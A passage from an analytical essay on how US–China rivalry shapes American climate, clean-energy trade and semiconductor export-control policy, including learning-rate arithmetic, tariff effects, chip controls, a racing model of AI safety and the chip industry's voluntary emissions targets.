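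Gas prices probably mattered more. The International Energy Agency calculates that expensive gas led American power companies to burn more coal, which added over 75 million tonnes of emissions. Drawing on an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group, the Express Tribune's *Winter, AI drive US emissions* (2026) also attributes the increase to a cold winter, and reports that most effects of Trump's policies are still to come. Rhodium's figures in the Digital Journal show that coal plants generated 13% more electricity than in 2024 and solar plants 34% more.

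Coal's recovery may not last. According to the Institute for Energy Research, a group that favours fossil fuels, companies retired only 2.5 gigawatts of coal capacity in the first eleven months of 2025, compared with an average of almost nine gigawatts a year since 2020. But the IEA expects emissions from American power plants to fall by 1.4% a year between 2026 and 2030. In a forecast summarized by REGlobal, federal support also slows coal's decline but does not reverse it.

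### Would AI policy alone have led here?

Trump's emergency order defined energy to include coal, oil, gas, uranium, hydropower and geothermal heat, but left out wind and solar power. Congress has also begun to phase out the wind and solar subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's main climate law. These decisions seem inconsistent with the stated fear of running out of electricity for AI, since an administration driven mainly by that fear would want every source it could get quickly. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, argues that wind and solar, with batteries, are the cheapest and fastest way to power data centres. Much of the new Chinese capacity that American officials worry about is solar and wind.

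Burgum's defence is that data centres run at night and wind and solar plants produce power only some of the time. This real engineering problem justifies keeping some gas, nuclear or even coal plants available, but not discouraging solar power, which saves fuel whenever the sun shines and can charge batteries for the evening.

Gas exports pose a similar problem because they make electricity more expensive for American data centres, though they may be good for business or diplomacy. Trump restarted approvals for new export terminals on his first day back in office, and rising exports helped raise domestic gas prices in 2025.

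The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Trump was promising to revive coal in 2017, when few politicians talked about data centres. Keeping the J.H. Campbell plant open does little for AI nationally, because it provides about 1.4 gigawatts of the country's more than 1,200 gigawatts of capacity. A single plant can still matter to a local grid in a heatwave. Without competition from China, the administration would probably still have supported coal and left Paris, but it might have had more trouble defending emergency orders and would have had less reason to speed up nuclear power. The AI argument probably strengthened policies that already had other supporters.

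### The endangerment finding

In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on car emissions and supported other climate rules. The repeal probably matters more for domestic emissions than leaving the UN convention, because it removes the basis for binding rules.

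The EPA relied mainly on the wording of the Clean Air Act. It argued that the section on vehicles covered pollution that harms people locally or regionally, and that Congress would have stated more clearly if it meant to grant a power as large as climate regulation. Bush had made a similar claim in his 2001 letter, which said carbon dioxide was not a "pollutant" under the Act. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 2007. The EPA also argued that even eliminating emissions from American vehicles would barely affect the global climate.

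None of these arguments depends on the US having a rival. The last one depends on how much the rest of the world emits, but it would work equally well if those emissions came only from friendly countries. It was politicians such as Burgum who talked about China. Around the time of the repeal, he called the energy transition a "semi-religion" built on fear of a degree of warming by 2100, according to E&E News' *Burgum calls energy transition a 'fantasy' as EPA guts climate regulations*.

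The EPA's legal reasoning for repealing the endangerment finding is weaker evidence about motive than it seems. Courts judge whether an agency has followed the law, and the Clean Air Act doesn't require the EPA to consider the balance of power with China, so the agency's lawyers had good reason to leave China out even if it was the president's main concern. But opponents of climate regulation had attacked the finding since 2009, long before the AI race, and a Republican administration sympathetic to them would probably have repealed it even without the rivalry with China.

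### Free riders abroad or losers at home

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in their 2020 article "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" that fear of free riding explains climate policy less well than conflict within countries between those who would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain. They found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, with or without a treaty to discourage free riding. For example, the European Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol and launched its carbon market after Bush rejected the treaty, even though the United States was the largest emitter at the time.

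Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that this evidence doesn't count against free riding, because the theory doesn't predict that governments will copy each other. In the version of the earlier emissions game where free riding alone creates a prisoner's dilemma, free riding stops both states from cutting, but neither has a reason to respond to the other, because each loses by cutting whatever its rival does. Europe's decision to go ahead could mean that it valued its own cuts more, or that it would have cut even further if others had joined.

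Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, and free riding probably helps explain why nearly every country does less than would be best for the world. But it is much worse at explaining why American policy keeps changing direction. Those changes followed the party in the White House and the industries and voters that each party wanted to please. Clinton's government signed Kyoto and Bush rejected it. Obama joined Paris, Trump left, Biden returned and Trump left again. China was a large and growing emitter throughout, and its conduct didn't swing with American elections.

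China had a more lasting influence on the kind of agreement American presidents thought they could join. The Byrd–Hagel vote showed that the Senate would reject binding limits that exempted China, and even presidents who wanted to cut emissions had to work around that. The Paris Agreement doesn't legally bind countries to meet their targets, partly so that Obama could join without a Senate vote. This also made it easy for Trump to leave.

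Official documents such as speeches and legal orders can't show how much any one politician cared about China, because their writers choose reasons they expect to persuade an audience or hold up in court. The 1997 debate is more revealing than most because senators with different aims had to explain themselves to each other. Even there, a senator may have sincerely feared Chinese competition and also wanted to protect coal miners, without knowing which concern mattered more.

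Politicians' responses to a rival's actions are better evidence of their motives. Byrd wanted China to accept a specific, dated commitment, which could be modest at first. By 2015 China had come close, promising that its emissions would peak by about 2030, although the promise wasn't binding and allowed emissions to keep growing until then. A government whose main objection was China's exemption might have welcomed this and pressed for a stricter target. Trump instead left the Paris Agreement and complained about China's coal plants.

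## Competition in solar power, batteries and electric cars

Some American foreign-policy writers think rivalry could push both countries to do more about climate change, whereas politicians who cite China against climate policy treat rivalry as a reason to do less. In *Competition with China Can Save the Planet*, Erickson and Collins (2021) argued that the United States should stop courting China over climate change. They expected China to demand concessions on other issues, such as American silence about its conduct in the South China Sea, and then to break its climate promises. They had some grounds for this. When the Biden administration said it would pursue climate talks while pressing China on human rights, a Chinese spokesman replied that climate cooperation was "closely linked with bilateral relations as a whole".

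Erickson and Collins wanted a coalition of mostly industrialized countries to tax goods according to the emissions from making them. Chinese exporters that relied on coal power would lose sales until China cleaned up its energy supply. The EU's border carbon charge works in a similar way, but fewer countries support it.

Geall, Peters and colleagues replied in *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change?* that the United States "won't get there by picking a fight with China". The Quincy Institute's *Sanctions are no climate fix* objects more specifically that outside pressure would probably unite China's leaders, state energy companies and coal-dependent local governments, and make the climate crisis worse. Nobody has tested the proposal, because the coalition never formed and the EU's charge still covers only a small share of emissions. The small fall in Chinese emissions that the Global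 Carbon Project expects for 2026 must therefore have other causes.

Colgan and Miller (2022), in *The rewards of rivalry*, also think competition can spur climate progress. They describe a contest between two hierarchies as well as two states. To win other countries' support, a leading power has to offer them something, and cheap clean energy is an obvious candidate.

### How subsidies lower costs

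The more persuasive version of the argument is that competition to lead an industry makes its products cheaper. A government that wants to lead subsidizes producers or guarantees them customers. As output grows, producers get better at their work and each unit costs less. Eventually people buy the product because it is cheaper than the fossil alternative, and emissions fall even if the government cared only about national power. In the earlier emissions game, a state refused to cut emissions alone once w, its dislike of its rival's gains, passed 0.25. If the cut cost nothing, that threshold would rise to 1.

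Economists measure this process with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. After n doublings at a learning rate of r, the cost is (1 − r)ⁿ times what it was. Our World in Data puts the rate for solar panels at 20%. A panel that costs $100 would therefore cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three, when cumulative output would be eight times its starting level. Human Progress cites a newer industry estimate of 26% for 1976 to 2025. At that rate, the same panel would cost $41 after three doublings.

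Each doubling of cumulative production takes more panels than the last. If the world has made one million, three doublings require another seven million, and the next three require 56 million. This is why a huge subsidized market matters so much. But a learning rate is only a correlation between production and price, and the causation partly runs the other way, since cheaper panels also sell better. Recent prices also exaggerate the progress because manufacturers have been selling at a loss, which they can't do forever. The ten largest lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to IEA's *Recent trends*.

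Rivalry with the United States deserves only part of the credit. Much of the early demand came from Germany, which paid generous prices for solar power and wasn't trying to outdo China. The clearest case of rivalry helping was accidental. CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* describes how American duties and European trade investigations in 2012 cut Chinese manufacturers off from foreign customers. Hundreds of companies stopped operating, and Beijing rescued the industry partly by setting aggressive targets for installing panels at home.

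### China's share and the fall in prices

China now dominates every stage of production. The solar figures below come from CSIS and cover 2024, and the rest come from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) and cover 2025.

| Product | China's share of world production |
|---|---|
| Polysilicon, the raw material for most panels | 93% |
| Solar wafers | 97% |
| Solar cells | 92% |
| Solar panels (modules) | 86% |
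| Battery anode material | More than 90% |
| Battery cathode material | About 85% |
| Battery cells | More than 80% |
| Electric cars | 70–75% |

Solar panel prices have fallen by around 50% since 2023 and battery prices by 30%, according to the IEA. According to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), the average battery pack then rose from $111 to $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, though it still costs 92% less than in 2010 after adjusting for inflation.

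These prices have changed what countries build. The IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives* estimates that around 80% of the world's solar and wind power now costs less than power from coal or gas. Outside China, Europe and the United States, imports from China made up 55% of electric car sales in 2025, up from about 10% in 2021. In Mexico, those imports have brought the average price of a battery-powered car down to that of a conventional one, according to IEA (2026).

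Other countries can't assume that China will keep subsidizing their energy transition. IEA PVPS reports that China abolished its tax rebate for solar exports in April 2026, and the rebate for batteries ends in January 2027.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

President Biden's Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean electricity, clean-technology factories and electric car purchases. Its supporters defended it as climate policy and as a way to win manufacturing back from China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned in a 2023 speech that a hostile country could use clean-energy supplies as a weapon, the way oil producers used oil in the 1970s.

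The law's tax credit for electric cars also reflected the rivalry with China. To qualify for the credit of up to $7,500, a car had to be assembled in North America, and from 2024 it could not contain Chinese battery components. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat whose vote the bill needed, had insisted on strict sourcing rules because he didn't want American transport to depend on foreign supply chains. These conditions got the bill through the Senate but reduced the number of cars that qualified. No Republican in either chamber voted for the bill, despite the appeal to competition with China.

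Trump's budget law of July 2025 removed much of the act:

- The credits for buying electric cars ended that September, and the one for home solar panels ended in December.
- Wind and solar farms had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027. The Treasury soon made it harder for developers to show that they had started.
- Batteries for the grid, nuclear power and geothermal plants kept their credits into the 2030s.
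- Most factory credits also survived, with new limits on Chinese ownership and components.

Congress mostly kept the subsidies for manufacturers and cut those for their customers. The argument about competing with China may have helped to protect the factories, although many are in Republican districts, which alone would give Republicans reason to protect them. The argument did much less to cut emissions, which depends on drivers buying electric cars instead of petrol ones. According to the IEA, North American electric car production grew by 10% in 2025 while sales fell.

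### What separate supply chains cost

In *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, Helveston, He and Davidson (2022) estimated how much countries had saved by buying solar panels on a world market. They measured how prices in the United States, Germany and China had fallen with experience, allowing for changes in the price of silicon. They then modelled what would have happened if each country had gradually shifted, over ten years, to making all its own panels and had learned only from its own installations.

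If solar supply chains had been national rather than global, panels in the United States would have cost $877 per kilowatt of capacity in 2020 instead of $424. Germans would have paid 83% more and the Chinese 54% more. The global market saved the three countries $67 billion between 2008 and 2020, including $36 billion for China and $24 billion for the United States. Helveston and colleagues projected that national supply chains would make panels 20–30% more expensive in 2030.

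The model probably exaggerates the loss of learning, since engineers can copy foreign methods even when their country blocks foreign panels. But it leaves out the cost of building new supply chains. It also assumes that countries would install just as many panels at the higher price, so it omits the extra emissions if developers cancelled solar farms. Panels make up only 20–40% of the cost of most installations, so a 20–30% rise in their price would make those installations 4–12% more expensive. That would slow the switch to solar but not stop it.

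World prices have since fallen much faster than the model projected. Panels sold for about $90 per kilowatt at the end of 2025, according to Human Progress, less than Helveston and colleagues expected even China to pay in 2030. The United States, however, is acting to raise the price of imported panels. SMM's *US Finalizes Section 232 Measures on Polysilicon* (2026) describes a proclamation by Trump that sets a minimum price of $380 per kilowatt for imported panels from 4 December 2026, and a 15% tariff on panels from most countries.

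This minimum is about four times the world price. In 2020 dollars it is roughly $300, within the range of $287 to $320 that Helveston and colleagues projected for American panels in 2030 under national supply. Prices for American buyers will suddenly rise by less than fourfold, because earlier duties had already raised them. Canary Media's *How America’s solar industry is reacting as big new tariffs set in* predicts that higher panel prices will affect how much solar power the country builds and will hurt large solar farms more than rooftop installers.

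In 2025, battery packs cost 44% more in North America than in China, and 56% more in Europe, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). A year later, packs cost more in North America than in Europe. Prices had risen by 16% in North America, to $145 per kilowatt-hour, and fallen by 4% in Europe, to $130, according to 陆's *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (2026). The Chinese price was $88. Europe could still buy cheap Chinese batteries, and suppliers there competed hard. Both regions faced the same world market for lithium, so American tariffs and local-content rules probably explain much of the difference, though buyers in the two regions may also want different kinds of battery.

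### The case for tariffs

The tariffs have moved production to the United States. The IEA found that the share of American demand met by domestic factories rose by 40 percentage points for solar panels and 25 for battery cells between 2023 and 2025. Tax credits and changes in trade offset about half the added cost. The agency expects the country to be nearly self-sufficient in panels by 2030, partly because it expects Americans to install fewer.

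Supporters of tariffs worry most about dependence on China. The IEA's *Supply chain risks and industrial competitiveness* estimates that if China stopped exporting battery parts and materials, electric car factories elsewhere would lose $17 billion of output a month. Each of the main clean-energy supply chains has at least one step where producers outside China could meet less than a quarter of demand outside China. A single factory in Inner Mongolia can make enough wafers for all the solar panels that the European Union and India install. China has also recently limited rare-earth exports, which makes the danger less hypothetical.

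Still, dependence on panels is less dangerous than dependence on fuel. Power stations that burn Russian gas run short within weeks or months if Russia stops selling it. Installed solar panels keep producing electricity for decades, so a country that China stopped supplying would have time to find another source. It could also stockpile panels or subsidize a few domestic factories as insurance. Foreign software in batteries and control systems poses a more immediate risk to the grid, but security standards address that risk better than a tariff does.

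Polysilicon is also used in computer chips, which ties the tariffs to the AI race. The White House says the American share of world capacity fell from 50% in 2005 to less than 2% in 2024 (Deccan Chronicle, *US Unveils 15% Tariff on Key Material for Solar Panels and Microchips*, 2026). Earlier tariffs caused part of that fall. When the United States taxed Chinese panels, China retaliated against American polysilicon, and Helveston and colleagues call that industry the trade war's first casualty. Cai (2026), in *Polysilicon and the Merits of Trade Measures as Industrial Policy*, doubts that trade measures can rebuild American capacity without domestic subsidies and a coordinated market among countries other than China.

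The moral case for tariffs is that low prices do not justify forced labour. There are serious allegations of forced labour in Xinjiang, which produces much of the world's solar-grade polysilicon. But a tariff still lets in goods made with forced labour if the importer pays the duty, and it also taxes panels made by free workers. Since 2022 the United States has banned goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove they were made without forced labour. With reliable tracing of materials, such a ban addresses the abuse more directly than a tariff.

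### Carbon capture and AI safety

Rivalry helps the climate most when a clean product replaces a dirty one and saves the buyer money. Carbon capture at a cement works does neither, because it adds equipment to the factory's costs and the customer gets the same cement. If capture cost €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and, like solar panels, became 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative capacity, three doublings would cut the cost to about €51. A factory owner who could release the gas for free still wouldn't pay that. With a carbon price of €80 per tonne, the owner would save about €29 per tonne by capturing it.

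In the IEA's scenario based on governments' stated policies, the market for clean energy technologies reaches almost $3 trillion in 2035, while the market for steel, cement, aluminium and ammonia made with almost no emissions reaches $20 billion. Developers have not yet committed money to almost 90% of the carbon capture projects they have announced. A government could subsidize carbon capture in the hope of exporting the equipment, but few customers would buy it unless other governments made pollution expensive.

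Some AI safety work resembles solar power, because a more reliable model sells better in either country. Training models on human feedback is probably the best example. Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop the method, and it later made chatbots useful enough to sell. But it also helped to start the present race, whereas cheap solar panels don't make the remaining coal plants more dangerous. A model that has learned to please people may also still be unsafe.

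Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and delaying a release because of the results, are more like carbon capture than solar power. Experience may make the tests cheaper, but they earn the developer almost nothing. Governments could change that by making developers liable for disasters or requiring them to buy insurance, so that careful companies paid less. As with a carbon price, competition would then reward precautions that companies now have little reason to take, but a government would have to adopt the rule first.

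## Semiconductor policy

China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, but the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and a handful of firms sell the machines that chip factories need. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. A factory that can't buy from these firms has few alternatives, so the Dutch, Japanese and US governments can limit which chips China can make.

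Export controls are laws that ban the sale of listed goods or technology to foreign buyers, or require a license for it. They are meant to slow a rival, whereas a safety rule slows the country that adopts it. Export controls therefore appeal to people who accept the rivalry argument, though they also cost American companies sales.

### Closing gaps, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the US government wanted to keep its lead in chips and AI, slow China's efforts to build its own chip industry, and keep the technology from China's military, which draws on civilian companies.

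Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections. Nvidia cut the connection speed of its chips from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the slower versions in China. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its language model.

A year later the bureau tightened the rule because the slower chips still offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in CSIS, 2025). The new limits were based on a chip's total processing power and its processing power relative to its size, so chipmakers could no longer avoid them by slowing the connections. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less processing power but fast memory, so it was better at running finished models than at training new ones.

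In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. In its last week, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule to address third countries, where Chinese companies could buy or rent computing power. The rule exempted 18 close partners, limited how much computing power companies could buy in most other countries, and kept China and Russia almost entirely shut out.

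### Reversals and new curbs

The second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It first required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China, then approved sales in August 2025 in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. The payment did not make the chip any less useful to China's military, so the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the security reasons for restricting sales. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Constitution forbids export taxes and that a federal law forbids the Bureau of Industry and Security from charging for licences.

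In January 2026 the bureau also agreed to decide case by case whether to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter can ship China at most half as many chips of a given model as it has shipped to American customers. It must also show that no American buyer will have to wait, and have an independent American laboratory test samples. The bureau justified the change as necessary to maintain American technological superiority, which was also the reason for the original ban.

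The US government changed direction again on 16 November 2026. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a rule that requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless an American company runs the data centre. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies using American chips "to train advanced SI [super intelligence] models", as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

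The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department considers less dangerous. But Alibaba began as an online retailer and ByteDance as a social media company, and both now develop leading AI models. The rule's effect will depend largely on how officials apply the exemption.

Domestic politics probably affected the timing. Megaspeed, a cloud company, was under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, though it says it obeys the law. The Commerce Department emphasized that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Trump said one side of the dispute within his administration wanted "to be friendly with China" and the other wanted "a blowup", and called both views acceptable.

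### China's answers

China also has leverage over the supply chain because it produces most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it, and ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths (Cui, *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*). According to Freshfields' *China intensifies export controls over rare earths and related technologies*, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a covered product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value.

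Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a Chinese spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to the American rule. That may explain the timing, but officials are unlikely to have drafted six detailed announcements in ten days, so China had probably prepared at least some of them already. China then suspended the controls for a year, according to the law firm Pillsbury, as part of a trade truce that now runs until 10 January 2027.

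Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. The H200 met similar resistance. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Beijing had delayed purchases while officials argued over whether buying the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. China's leading AI companies wanted them.

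In October 2026 China proposed restrictions on exports of its own technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 additions in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of the core technology in AI models trained on sensitive national data and in AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through an online programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal seems intended more to keep know-how in China than to stop foreigners from using Chinese AI.

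China condemned the American rule of November 2026 as "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's own rare-earth controls would reach at least as far into other countries' trade. Each government now claims the right to regulate sales between two foreign companies if the product contains enough of its technology or materials.

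### Room for safety or more mistrust

Some people who worry about AI safety support chip controls because they think a bigger lead lets American companies take more care. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so doubling the lead could double the safety level.

But controls may also increase enmity. In this model, they make the leader more careful only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If the lead doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 and enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the safety level would stay at 0.6. Controls may also tempt the laggard to cut corners, since caution would leave it further behind.

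The model also assumes that the leader uses its lead to work on safety. The American government has mostly treated its lead as something to protect, and Trump cited it as a reason not to slow down. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the controls does not list safety work among their aims. A company might still use the extra time for safety, but only if it worries more about China than about its American competitors, which the controls do not slow.

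For someone who cares only about the American lead in AI, chip policy matters far more than safety rules. Scott Alexander cited a projection in which chip sales to China cut the American compute advantage from tenfold to twofold. That would shorten a 24-month lead by almost 17 months (24 × log₁₀ 5), compared with six days for the safety rules he considered.

Critics such as Paul Triolo of the Asia Society think the controls start a cycle in which "every control invites retaliation". The events of autumn 2025 fit that description, even if China had prepared its response in advance. This is a security dilemma in which both countries end up with less secure supplies.

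There is also some evidence that controls make it harder to talk about safety. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to Lee, Chinese officials at first suspected hype or a pretext for denying China access. That suspicion was reasonable after four years of chip controls. They then began to worry that American companies could keep such models to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed, which gave Beijing a reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication.

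The controls haven't prevented negotiations. China published its draft AI controls while the two governments were making progress on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Talks might have gone further without the chip dispute, but there is no way to observe that.

American officials have also used the controls as bargaining chips. In July 2025 they dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. Former officials object that the United States used to refuse such trades. In 2025 the United States relaxed the controls in return for magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue, though a government could in principle seek a commitment on AI safety instead.

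### Chinese output, smuggling and compute

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia could have applied to sell 500,000 H200s to China if it had shipped a million to American customers. Exports on that scale would have added much more to Chinese compute than Huawei's whole output in 2025. Huawei has had time to expand since then, so its output may now be a good deal higher.

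Smuggling has weakened the controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* estimated that smaller Chinese businesses had smuggled in about 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips by late 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, later estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024 alone, with a best guess of 140,000. The true number is uncertain, but smuggling may well have rivalled Huawei's production.

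Johnson reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips. Even if only a quarter reached China, those 100,000 chips would equal half of Kessler's figure for Huawei.

Chinese AI companies could rent restricted chips overseas more easily than they could smuggle them into China. According to AsiaOne, billions of dollars' worth of these chips went to overseas data centres used by Chinese AI companies because the Trump administration neither enforced nor replaced the Diffusion Rule until November 2026. Counting only the chips inside China therefore understates how much compute Chinese companies can use.

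Still, China is short of compute. Lee writes that for some work Chinese AI companies have no real domestic substitute for American chips. The black market in chips is also a sign of shortage, because its buyers can't get what they want legally. Total chip sales grew by 17.9% in China in 2025 and by 31.4% in the Americas, according to the World Semiconductor Council (2026), the international body of chip industry associations. This is consistent with controls holding back Chinese purchases, though the figures include chips for phones and cars and don't measure unmet demand.

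DeepSeek used the H800, a chip Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States closed the loophole in late 2023. Critics often cite DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls failed, but it is better evidence that the first rule was weak than that controls in general don't work. It also shows that Chinese engineers can do a lot with somewhat worse hardware. The controls have probably widened the gap in compute more than the gap between the two countries' best models.

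The claim that export controls spur Chinese self-sufficiency is partly right. In 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, China adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. But the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to cooperate, since a buyer that can't get Nvidia's chips has to help get Huawei's chips working. Beijing's hesitation over Nvidia's H200 suggests that relaxing the controls doesn't reverse this.

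Chinese leaders accepted slower progress for their AI companies in return for less dependence on the United States. They didn't do this for safety, but they evidently rank some goals above speed, contrary to the assumption that China will do anything to speed up its AI.

### An exemption from environmental review

Competition over chips has also weakened an environmental rule. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they approve or fund, and usually to let the public comment. The subsidies offered under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 made many American chip plants subject to such a review for the first time.

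In 2024 Congress exempted subsidized semiconductor plants from federal environmental review if construction began by the end of that year, if they received only loans or loan guarantees, or if grants covered no more than 10% of their cost. The law also made it easier for the Commerce Department to skip detailed reviews when a company expanded on an existing site.

In the House debate on the *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (Congressional Record, 2024), Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, said that reviews took four and a half years on average. Jen Kiggans, a Virginia Republican, concluded, "We cannot afford to lose this race with China." Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat whose district has a large Intel plant, said he didn't want to "lose a single day in the global semiconductor arms race".

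The speakers were vague about China's role. Lucas said American technology companies got as much as 90% of their chips from Taiwan, while Kiggans said the United States had relied "almost entirely on China" for chipmaking. Only Lucas's version fits the facts about advanced chips. The danger is that China might blockade or invade Taiwan, which is a good reason to build plants elsewhere but not necessarily a reason to skip a review.

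Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, replied that "the rush is fake" and reminded members that chipmaking had left Silicon Valley with more of the country's worst toxic waste sites than anywhere else. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, quoted the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who had testified that her department was on track to finish the reviews before it awarded any money. Congress had already shortened the process for chip plants. If Raimondo was right, the exemption could save little time, and the rivalry argument's first premise was weak in this case.

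The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to The Hill's *Biden signs bill cutting environmental reviews for semiconductor industry* (2024). The House then passed it by 257 votes to 125, with more than 100 Democrats against, and President Biden signed it on 2 October 2024 without comment. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, said the law removed "the last remaining federal lever" for assessing how the semiconductor plants would affect drinking water, air and the climate. Opponents worried especially about PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that researchers have linked to some cancers.

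The law did not relax any limit on pollution. Plants still need permits under federal clean air and water laws and must follow state rules. But the public lost a study of all the effects together, done before the government committed its money, and a chance to object. Supporters could fairly argue that a privately funded plant wouldn't have needed the review.

The effect on construction was probably small. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House of Representatives aims to streamline fab projects* expected most plants to qualify through the first condition because Intel and TSMC were already building. The exemption must have saved those companies far less than four and a half years, though it may have spared them lawsuits and redesigns. The environmental harm is even harder to measure because the missing studies would have described it.

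Rivalry with China seems to have mattered more here than in the decisions to leave the Paris Agreement. Without it, Congress might never have subsidized the plants, and a unanimous Senate vote to weaken this law would have been much less likely. But local jobs and an older Republican campaign against environmental reviews also contributed. Pallone noted that only 24 House Republicans had voted for the chip subsidies in 2022, so many in the party were more willing to cut reviews to compete with China than to spend money on it.

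### The chipmakers' climate agreement

Chipmakers in rival countries have cooperated for more than 25 years on the environmental problem caused by perfluorinated compounds (PFCs), gases they use to etch circuits and clean equipment. Tonne for tonne, these gases typically warm the planet thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide, and some last in the atmosphere for thousands of years.

In April 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, which then represented the chip industries of the United States, Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, set a joint target for cutting emissions of the fluorinated greenhouse gases used in chipmaking. According to EPA's *International Activities*, its members made more than 90% of the world's chips. The base year was 1995 for the United States, Japan and Europe. South Korea and Taiwan had used almost none of the gases that year, and a 10% cut from that level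 would have practically barred them from making modern chips, so the council gave them later base years.

| Period | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To 2010 | Total emissions 10% below the base year | 32% below |
| 2010–2020 | Emissions relative to output down by 30% | Down by 22.9% |
| 2022–2030 | Prevent 85% of emissions, up from 82.6% | Not yet known |

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011) reports the first result, and ESIA's *Global Semiconductor Industry Meets to Discuss Challenges and Ambitions Beyond the Pandemic* (2021) reports the second. These are the industry's own figures. The council publishes only combined totals, so outsiders can't tell which companies reduced their emissions. The agreement is voluntary, and missing the second target carried no penalty.

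The targets have also become less demanding. The first limited total emissions, but the second allowed them to rise as long as output rose faster. A 22.9% cut in emissions per unit of output would not have stopped total emissions from rising if output grew by more than 30%. Under the current target, the share of gas that escapes should fall from 17.4% to 15%, but a 16% increase in gas use would cancel that out. With demand for AI chips booming, this could happen well before 2030.

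China's industry association joined the council in 2006, seven years after the first target was set, and had to negotiate its own goal. It is still a member. In June 2026, despite the export controls, Chinese and American executives met in Geneva and agreed to keep collecting emissions data using a common method.

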